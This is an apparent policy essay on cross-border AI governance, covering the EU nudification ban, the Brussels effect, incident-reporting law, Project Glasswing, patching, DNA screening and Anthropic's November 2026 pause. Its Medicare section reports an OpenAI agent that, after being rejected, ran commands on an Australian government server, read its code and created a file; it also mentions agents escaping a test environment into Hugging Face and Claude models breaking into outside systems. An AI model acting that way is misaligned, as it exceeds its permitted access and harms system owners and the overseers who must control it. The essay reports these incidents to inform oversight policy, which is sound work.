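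Victims can also sue, but this is harder when the defendant is foreign. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts could hear it and whose law applied. Tran also describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. A patient who gets bad advice can probably hold the local firm responsible, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

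### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU wrote its AI Act to cover many foreign companies. Under Article 2, it applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to providers and professional users outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A Californian company that sells an image editor to Germans has to comply, and a company that edits pictures in California and sends them to a client in Germany may have to as well.

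The Act exempts military and national security systems and purely personal use. Because of the personal-use exemption, it imposes no duties on a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, so national criminal law has to cover such cases. The Act also exempts many free, open-source systems, but not from its bans on certain practices.

A 2026 amendment added nudification to those prohibited practices, and the ban has applied since 2 December. It covers tools that create or alter sexually explicit images so they seem to show an identifiable real person who has not consented, as Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* explains. For prohibited practices, the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

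A company the size of X has a lot to lose from such a fine, but the owner of a small nudification app may have no office in Europe, no known name and little money that a court could seize. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that, it said, kept placing advertisements for its CrushAI apps after Meta had repeatedly removed them. Meta also described other advertisers of such apps who quickly set up new web addresses when it blocked the old ones. If a company with Meta's resources has trouble keeping these apps out of its own advertising, a national regulator will have trouble keeping them off the internet.

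The Commission seems to have understood this. As the ban took effect, it asked Apple's App Store, Google Play, Google Search and Meta what they do to protect people from these tools. Such questions do not mean that a company has broken the law, but they can lead to an investigation and a fine. Removing an app from both stores and from search results would keep it from curious schoolboys who would otherwise find it in a minute, but would barely affect someone who already has the address or can run an image model on a home computer.

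Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has. The ban does add to the existing rules, because a regulator can more easily show that an app undresses people than that a platform misjudged its "systemic risks". But the pressure on app stores and search engines comes from the Digital Services Act, which predates the Grok scandal.

### When one market's rules spread

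A European rule can protect people in Brazil or Kenya if companies find it simplest to follow the rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. In the book *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford gives five conditions for it.

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its government has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
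- Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
- Companies cannot escape the rules by moving, because the rules follow the customer.
- Making different versions for different markets is impractical or too expensive.

The first four largely hold for the EU and AI, although the slow cases against X and Meta raise some doubt about enforcement. The fifth varies greatly between safeguards.

Suppose that a company earns E in Europe and W in the rest of the world. Complying in Europe costs it a, applying the rule elsewhere would cost a further b, and running a separate European version would cost s. Its profit is then

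One version everywhere: E + W − a − b

Two versions: E + W − a − s

Withdrawal from Europe: W

The rule spreads if b is less than s and Europe is still worth serving. The table uses invented figures, with E = 20 and W = 80.

| Situation | One version everywhere | Two versions | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate versions are expensive (a = 1, b = 4, s = 10) | 95 | 89 | 80 |
| Separate versions are cheap (a = 1, b = 4, s = 1) | 95 | 98 | 80 |
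| Complying costs more than Europe earns (a = 22, b = 4, s = 10) | 74 | 68 | 80 |

Grok's location-based block belongs in the second row. The operator of a hosted service knows roughly where its users are, so refusing a request in London and granting it in Dallas costs very little. Training a separate model for Europe would cost far more. A rule about training data, such as one that excludes sexual images, is therefore more likely to change a product worldwide than a rule about which answers a chatbot may give. Governments that hope for a Brussels effect should probably write more rules about training data, though these are also harder to check from outside.

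Companies sometimes hold a product back. Meta opened its social network Threads in the EU in December 2023, five months after its American launch, and Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for several months after they reached American ones. Meta's September 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images gave no rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there, so law-abiding European firms could not build on the models.

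### How an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare portal

The Australian case began on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), when OpenAI was testing an internal model by having it look up public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

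After the portal rejected its requests several times, the agent looked for a workaround. It found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's code and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The Medicare portal was one of at least four Australian government websites that OpenAI's agents had breached.

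Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that neither side noticed the breach promptly. OpenAI found it only when its security team reviewed billions of test and training runs.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
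| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and alerts the national cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI sent its warning to a mailbox where outside researchers and other members of the public can report security flaws, which is an odd way for a company to admit that its own software has broken in. Albanese called both the delay and the manner of the notice unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September without mentioning the breach. The company later said that Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had.

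OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would waste people's time, but 29 days is long when the flaw is still open and somebody else might find it. The Australian government then took nine more days to pass the news from a mailbox to the prime minister's office, a step that no foreign company could have taken for it.

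### Which law required a warning

Probably no rule required AI companies to tell the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that doing so was at their discretion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

Australia already required firms that suffer an intrusion to disclose it within 72 hours, but in this case OpenAI's agent was the intruder. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) describes a similar duty for AI companies whose products cause a breach as a possible new rule.

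American law did not fill the gap. The United States has no general duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI system. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, of at least bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

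Arnold and Llerena were writing about a different incident, in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for open models. They thought it arguable that no state law required a report of that incident. The Medicare breach looks like an even weaker case for required reporting under the same definition. It injured nobody, and the published account describes an agent getting past an Australian website's defences, with no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if a state law had applied, the report would have gone to an American state agency. Some of these laws restrict what the agency can pass on, so the report might never have reached the Australian government.

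Criminal law did not help much either. Breaking into a computer is a crime in Australia, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that a human who did this would face prosecution. But the federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. A case against OpenAI is harder because the company did not intend the breach, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent because it is not a person.

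### What Australia has proposed

On 10 November the Australian government announced that frontier AI companies would have to meet six duties to operate in Australia. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to secure their systems throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent testing, report incidents "rapidly", publish their safety frameworks and keep up with changes to the rules. A new regulator would enforce the duties with significant penalties. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and has not yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly".

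The duty to report would have had a limited effect in the June case. If OpenAI had been under a 72-hour deadline from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. Better monitoring matters more for that period. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), OpenAI has since added checks that let staff stop a training run when a model uses the internet in ways it should not.

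A deadline that starts at discovery could discourage companies from looking. OpenAI had something to disclose only because it searched its old records, and a less careful developer would have had nothing to report. One answer is the parliamentary committee's recommendation that regulators not base penalties on information from these reports, though they could still investigate independently. The government has agreed to explore such protections.

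The review that followed the breach also suggested a crime of "failure to prevent". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that it would apply when a company develops a model that does harm and did not take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would avoid the problem of intent, since prosecutors would have to prove carelessness rather than a plan to break in.

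Australia has some leverage to make foreign companies obey its laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both want to rent computing power in large data centres that still need Australian approval. Both told the inquiry that they would accept a duty to report, but this commits them to little until the details are settled. A developer with no customers, offices or data centres in Australia could ignore the law, even though its agents can reach an Australian website just as easily. The American government may also object. It has already called Australian plans to make technology companies responsible for users' safety "censorship".

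### What Australia would still need from the United States

Once its law is in force, Australia could punish a company that does business there for reporting an incident late, if the delay came to light. Discovering an unreported incident would be much harder. Australia might find signs of a break-in in its own server records, but the evidence of what the agent was trying to do, and whether it had done the same elsewhere, is in the developer's files. An American court or regulator can order a company in San Francisco to hand over those files, while an Australian regulator has to rely on threatening the company's business in Sydney, which may not be enough.

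An accident in progress is even harder for the affected country to stop. OpenAI could have halted the agent when it reached the Medicare portal, and the US government could in principle have required safeguards on internal tests. Australia could only have repaired the flaw beforehand.

The United States would need new powers to be much help. Arnold and Llerena want American reporting laws to cover models that companies use only internally and to require reports before serious harm occurs. They also favour sharing information with allies. The EU's AI Act already allows such sharing with non-EU countries that sign confidentiality agreements. Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours when a harm crosses borders. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised under the Paris Call of November to share alerts about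 serious incidents.

Australia's parliamentary committee wants closer oversight than reports allow. Its final report, described in Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), envisages evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access", and suggests that companies training models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Such evaluators might have spotted the June breach sooner, or at least asked why the Australian government had not been told. But an Australian working inside an American laboratory would be a foreign national with access to an unreleased model. The June order barring foreigners from two Claude models shows that the US government could try to end that access without consulting Australia.

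## Defences at home that work whoever built the model

Australia could repair the flaw in its Medicare portal without American help. An earlier repair would have closed that route to OpenAI's agent and to any criminal running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

Hardening means making a country's own targets more difficult to attack, and its appeal is that it works whoever built the model. Semafor's technology editor recommended it in July, when it had just become clear from K3 how little Washington could do about a Chinese model. A government that has no power over a foreign developer can still give orders to its own hospitals, banks and ministries. A repair also keeps working after the next model comes out, whereas a banned user may be back within days.

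Repairing software and screening orders for synthetic DNA both help protect against misuse of any AI model. A country acting alone gets much more protection from repairing software than from screening DNA orders.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. It began on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, which the US government closed to foreigners in June. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, so it let selected organisations use the model on their own code first.

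Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names twelve launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

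By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The counts below come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
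| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. VulnCheck's critical report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted even fewer, with only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. Both numbers come from Anthropic's own records. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the company was withholding details and asking people to trust it.

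Too few people are available to check and fix the flaws that AI models find. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used an ordinary public Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, because they did not have to persuade outside maintainers to do the work. Anthropic had manually checked only about 6,000 of the possible flaws it had found by October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). It now also sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to the people with the least time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and found that 19 described no vulnerability.

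VulnCheck also says that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It may be right, but the number would also be low if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Who had early access

In early June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warned that most governments and central banks outside the programme could come to depend on American firms for their security. Britain's AI Security Institute had access, and the European Union had been offered it. The same week, Anthropic extended the programme to more organisations abroad, including some in India, Canada, Australia and South Korea, according to Entrepreneur India's *Mythos is Coming to India* (2026).

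Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours big suppliers over a provincial hospital. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools. Jessica Ji of the research centre CSET doubts that organisations with few resources will benefit much, because critical infrastructure is very hard to patch even when the operator knows what is wrong (IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*).

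Outsiders benefit when partners share what they find. Confidentiality terms limited this sharing, but Anthropic relaxed them in May so partners could warn other companies, governments and the public, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Wider access carries its own risk, because the model could leak from any new partner. Nayyar (2026), in *'It is a Riddle, Wrapped in a Mystery, inside an Enigma'*, cites press reports that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China. In October Anthropic replaced the single list of partners with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

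### Why a repair works against every model

Fixing a security flaw in a program stops attacks that rely on it, whoever the attacker is and whatever AI model they use. A stronger model may find a different flaw in the same program, so defenders have to keep looking.

A repair to shared software can protect users in every country. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that a browser would accept as genuine. The maintainers wrote one repair, and a bank in Nairobi can install it as easily as one in New York. Writing a repair is therefore a best-shot problem, in which one successful effort is enough for everyone. A few companies can write many of the repairs. Nearly a quarter of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities are in Microsoft products.

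Installing security fixes is up to each country and organisation. In May 2017 a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, so hospitals that had installed it were much safer than those that had not.

A country does not fully control this protection, though, because many organisations pay outside companies to run their computers. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT service providers in an EU survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If a Danish clinic's provider is in another country, the clinic may be waiting for patches from a company that Danish regulators cannot easily hurry.

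### How long repairs take to arrive

Attackers can also use a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. Broadcom repaired a serious flaw in its VMware vCenter software on 29 July 2026, and attackers were exploiting it by 3 August. SC Media's *Patched VMware vCenter bug targeted in ransomware campaigns* describes intrusions in 47 countries, followed by ransomware about seven weeks after the repair. Such quick exploitation is not exceptional. The security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a serious flaw and its exploitation, according to Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026).

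Few organisations can match that. In internet scans of about 9,500 companies and public bodies, the credit rating agency Moody's found that half of the flaws attackers were known to exploit were still visible after 87 days (*Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region*, 2026). Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found a shorter median of 43 days, but this was up from 32 a year earlier (IT Brew's *By the numbers*).

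Hospitals are far slower, taking an average of 491 days to install critical security updates on their devices, according to MedWrench, a website about medical equipment. A hospital can't restart a ventilator that a patient is using, and staff worry that an update will disrupt their work. Health organisations fixed only 6% of the risks they identified in the first half of 2026, compared with 23% a year earlier, according to Paubox, which sells email security to them. The organisations were also finding many more serious flaws, so part of the fall reflects better searching.

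Utilities look more secure in external scans than they do from inside. In the Moody's scans, fewer than a third had left a known exploited flaw open for 45 days. But these scans cover only internet-facing systems, which usually don't include the machines that run pumps and turbines. Holm Security's *Three years and counting* (2026) found that the typical open critical flaw in industrial systems had been public for more than three years. Holm Security sells tools for finding such flaws, but the US standards agency NIST also says that industrial repairs are slow, because operators have to test them at length and wait for a planned shutdown.

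*A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023) found known flaws in over 45% of the services it checked in low-income countries, against about 9% in high-income ones. But even in rich countries, public bodies are slow to fix serious flaws. Those that used one scanning company fixed 8.3% of them within 90 days, while makers of consumer goods fixed 46.2%, according to Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026).

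These delays matter because defenders have limited time before attackers can download a model with the same abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute put that time at four to seven months for cyber abilities, down from six to ten (Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). A company that needs 87 days would usually finish in time if it started at once, but a hospital that needs 491 days would be nine to twelve months late.

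National policy seems to make a difference. Among advanced economies, Moody's found the fewest old flaws in Australia and New Zealand and the most in Japan and South Korea. It credits Australia's result to strict supervision of its financial sector and to a central agency that coordinates warnings. Older equipment explains some of Japan's trouble, so the comparison is only suggestive. A government can also pay for faster repairs. The US health research agency ARPA-H has committed up to $43 million to tools that would let hospitals secure vulnerable equipment in days instead of months (ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*).

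### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who uses a model to learn how to make a dangerous virus still needs biological material, and companies that make DNA to order are one source. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* calls these companies one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge and the ability to use it.

To screen an order, the company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks the customer's identity and whether they have a plausible reason to order. It then ships the order, holds it for questions or refuses it. Like a software repair, screening works regardless of which model, if any, the customer consulted.

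For years, companies that sell synthetic DNA screened orders voluntarily or not at all. In 2006 a Guardian journalist obtained a piece of modified smallpox DNA by mail from a supplier that had not screened the order. The United States made screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but in May 2025 the White House ordered officials to revise the requirement within 90 days. In July 2026, congressional researchers still could not establish whether officials had done so, according to Legis1 (2026). In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in asking for mandatory screening.

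A new US policy followed on 5 November. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report in a Chinese science newspaper, federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify their customers and screen orders. The government will phase the policy in over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST, which has to run much of the system, would get enough money.

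The policy does not cover private buyers who receive no federal funds. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress should cover them. A bill introduced in January would do so by having the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen all orders and customers, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

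Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, also mentions an initiative in New Zealand.

Screening is far from complete even where companies take part. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio describes its goals for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

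### When the buyer can order from another country

About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, by ChinaTalk's count. If American companies refuse an order, the customer can try a company in a country with looser rules. An outbreak that starts there can reach the United States by plane, so Americans bear part of the risk from suppliers their government doesn't regulate.

Suppose countries A and B each have one DNA supplier. To compare the two defences, this example uses one invented percentage per country for both the share of its computer systems it has repaired and the share of dangerous orders its supplier stops.

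| Situation | Unrepaired systems in A | Dangerous order succeeds if the buyer knows the laxer supplier | Dangerous order succeeds if the buyer picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 90%, B at 20% | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| A improves to 99% | 1% | 80% | About 41% |
| A stays at 90%, B improves to 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Country A removes nine tenths of its exposure to software attacks by improving its defences from 90% to 99%, whatever Country B does. Screening is a weakest-link problem, so the same effort there achieves nothing against a buyer who knows to order from B's supplier. Country A would gain far more by helping that supplier improve its screening.

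The last column shows why Sentinel Bio also wants governments and companies not to reveal which suppliers are lax. A buyer who has to guess will sometimes pick a careful supplier, which can then report the attempt to the police.

The United States may be able to raise foreign standards without a treaty. Hopkins expects suppliers abroad to adopt screening to keep their American customers, much as companies follow European rules to sell in Europe. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will end up screening everyone. But a foreign company could screen only its American orders, and a small supplier that sells nothing to the United States has no commercial reason to screen.

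A country can prepare for outbreaks it may fail to prevent. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees screening as one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. These preparations also help against natural epidemics, so a government can justify them even if it thinks an attack is unlikely.

### Whether defence is too slow

The usual objection to hardening is that attackers move faster. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites figures showing that the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 23 days in 2025. It adds that a working attack now appears 20 hours after discovery, though it may not be used until later.

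Faster repairs still help when attacks get faster. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the race between attacks and repairs. With the delays typical at the time, the share of exploitable systems peaks at 41% after 55 days, and 8.5% are still exploitable after a year. Most of the delay comes from installing repairs rather than writing them. If organisations installed repairs five times faster, exposure would be much shorter than it is today, even if attackers could build their tools instantly. Governments would therefore gain more from helping hospitals install repairs than from paying for another model that finds flaws.

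Some protections work even against flaws that nobody has discovered yet. If a hospital separates its scanners from its email system, an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the other. Requiring a second proof of identity at login stops many intruders who have stolen a password.

The feared wave of attacks had also not arrived by autumn. Rapid7 found that AI played an operational role in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked, and one of its executives said the explosion in discovered flaws had not led to a similar rise in their exploitation. Verizon's figure is higher, with generative AI assisting in 32% of break-ins through software flaws. By either measure, defenders still have some time, but hospitals and factories need more time than most.

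### Harms that nobody can patch

Hardening helps less against mass persuasion. It works by fixing software flaws, and voters' willingness to listen to strangers is not a flaw that any government should try to fix. The closest substitute is to limit how far the messages spread, as social media platforms did with the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi. But the platforms are often foreign companies, and a government that tells them what to delete can easily end up silencing its own critics.

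Persuasion is easier to defend against when it has to lead to an action that someone can check. Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. Because the bank could hold the payment, it didn't have to make anyone harder to fool. Elections lack this safeguard because officials can verify that a vote is genuine but not whether a foreign disinformation campaign influenced it.

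## One laboratory slowing down alone: Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Banks, hospitals and software maintainers need time to prepare for a new model, and its developer can give them more time by building or releasing it later. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was doing both, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

### What Anthropic stopped and what it continued

Anthropic's chief executive set out three measures and a plan for legislation in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

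| Measure | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay of at least six weeks | Pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the next model, from November to January | Research with existing models |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models until misuse filters improve | Sale of models already released |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Use of each new frontier model for research on making models more capable | Its use for safety and security research |

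The training delay postpones building a new model, while the release pause keeps finished models from the public. Some headlines treated these first two measures as one.

The sources also give different reasons for the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted to better protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused releases because its misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models.

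Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of the dozens of technical employees it had already transferred, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Amodei wants US law to require much of this from every frontier developer. His proposals include mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside each company, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build the next one. They would also let the government block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. But he opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

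### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

The estimate assumes research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's staff can still test training methods and write code with the models they have, so they should start in January with a better plan than they had in November. They mainly lose the help the new model would have given them in the meantime.

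A simplified formula shows the effect. If a delay lasts w days and research continues at a fraction r of its normal speed, the company falls behind by

D = w(1 − r)

| Research speed during the six weeks | Progress lost |
|---|---|
| 0% (everything stops) | 42 days |
| 50% | 21 days |
| 80% | About 8 days |
| 94% | About 2.5 days |

The AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but its result matches the last row.

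Competition limits the effect of a delay even if a company stops all research. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous ability on 1 March and a rival would reach it on 15 March. If Anthropic loses six weeks, it gets there on 12 April, but the rival still gets there on 15 March. The world gains only the two weeks of Anthropic's lead, or nothing if the rival was already ahead. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

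The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model, so each one contributes later to the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) models the wait's effect on the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones.

| Wait before each new model helps with research | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
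|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later* | 3.5 to 5 months later* | 126 days later |

\* Lifland's estimates are for a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The two analyses use the same underlying model, so their broad agreement doesn't confirm it. They also assume that developers keep the wait in place throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, which Anthropic has not promised. Gould and Bostock explain that even long waits achieve little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei (2026) hoped in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing might gain an extra year or two, far more than any of these estimates.

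### Misuse of the company's own models

Anthropic has much more control over the misuse of its own models than over the pace of the whole field. Fraudsters and other outsiders cannot use an unreleased model as long as the release pause lasts and nobody steals the weights. The pause has no effect on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released three weeks before the essay.

Anthropic's earlier handling of Mythos is the best evidence that holding back a model helps defenders. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a large part of its lead as a result. From April, Project Glasswing's partners used a version of the model to find flaws, and as far as anyone knows, attackers did not have it. Without such a programme, a release pause would give defenders more time but would not give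 them a new model to find flaws with.

An unreleased model can still do damage, as the agent in Australia's Medicare portal did. Anthropic therefore also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Earlier in the year, after Claude models had broken into outside systems, it paused work in some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed-off systems in which it tests models (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). These internal limits may be more useful than a later release date to a foreign government whose websites might be the next accidental target.

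Holding a model back also keeps it from companies that would copy it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American advances. If all the US laboratories held their models for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow its own developers without a treaty. Anthropic cannot produce the same effect alone, because companies that copy its models could copy GPT or Gemini instead.

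### From a promise to pause to a divided policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing, alone if necessary, if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle. The third version, from February 2026, replaced this commitment with two sets of measures. Anthropic will carry out the first set whatever its rivals do. It recommends the second, stricter set for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone.

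Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change. He told TIME magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced on. Chris Painter of METR, an independent evaluator, welcomed the policy's greater openness about risks. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that would cause alarm.

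A promise gives little protection if the company would probably break it under pressure, but a clear threshold lets outsiders see when the company has broken its promise. Anthropic adopted the November measures unilaterally, and it alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to end them.

Many people in the industry agree with Kaplan about the pressure. In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to slow the whole field. The letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that better tools would probably not be enough, because the hard part is getting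 rival states to commit to using them.

### Does restraint help if rivals don't follow?

Amodei's main argument for going first is that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the clearest recent example, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. But *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Amodei's essay, reports that neither company has fully provided this access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

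OpenAI had held back first in August, when it paused some work on its Astra model because of potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). These episodes show that a leading company can hold back without waiting for the others. They are weaker evidence that one company's restraint causes another's, since both faced similar accidents and public pressure.

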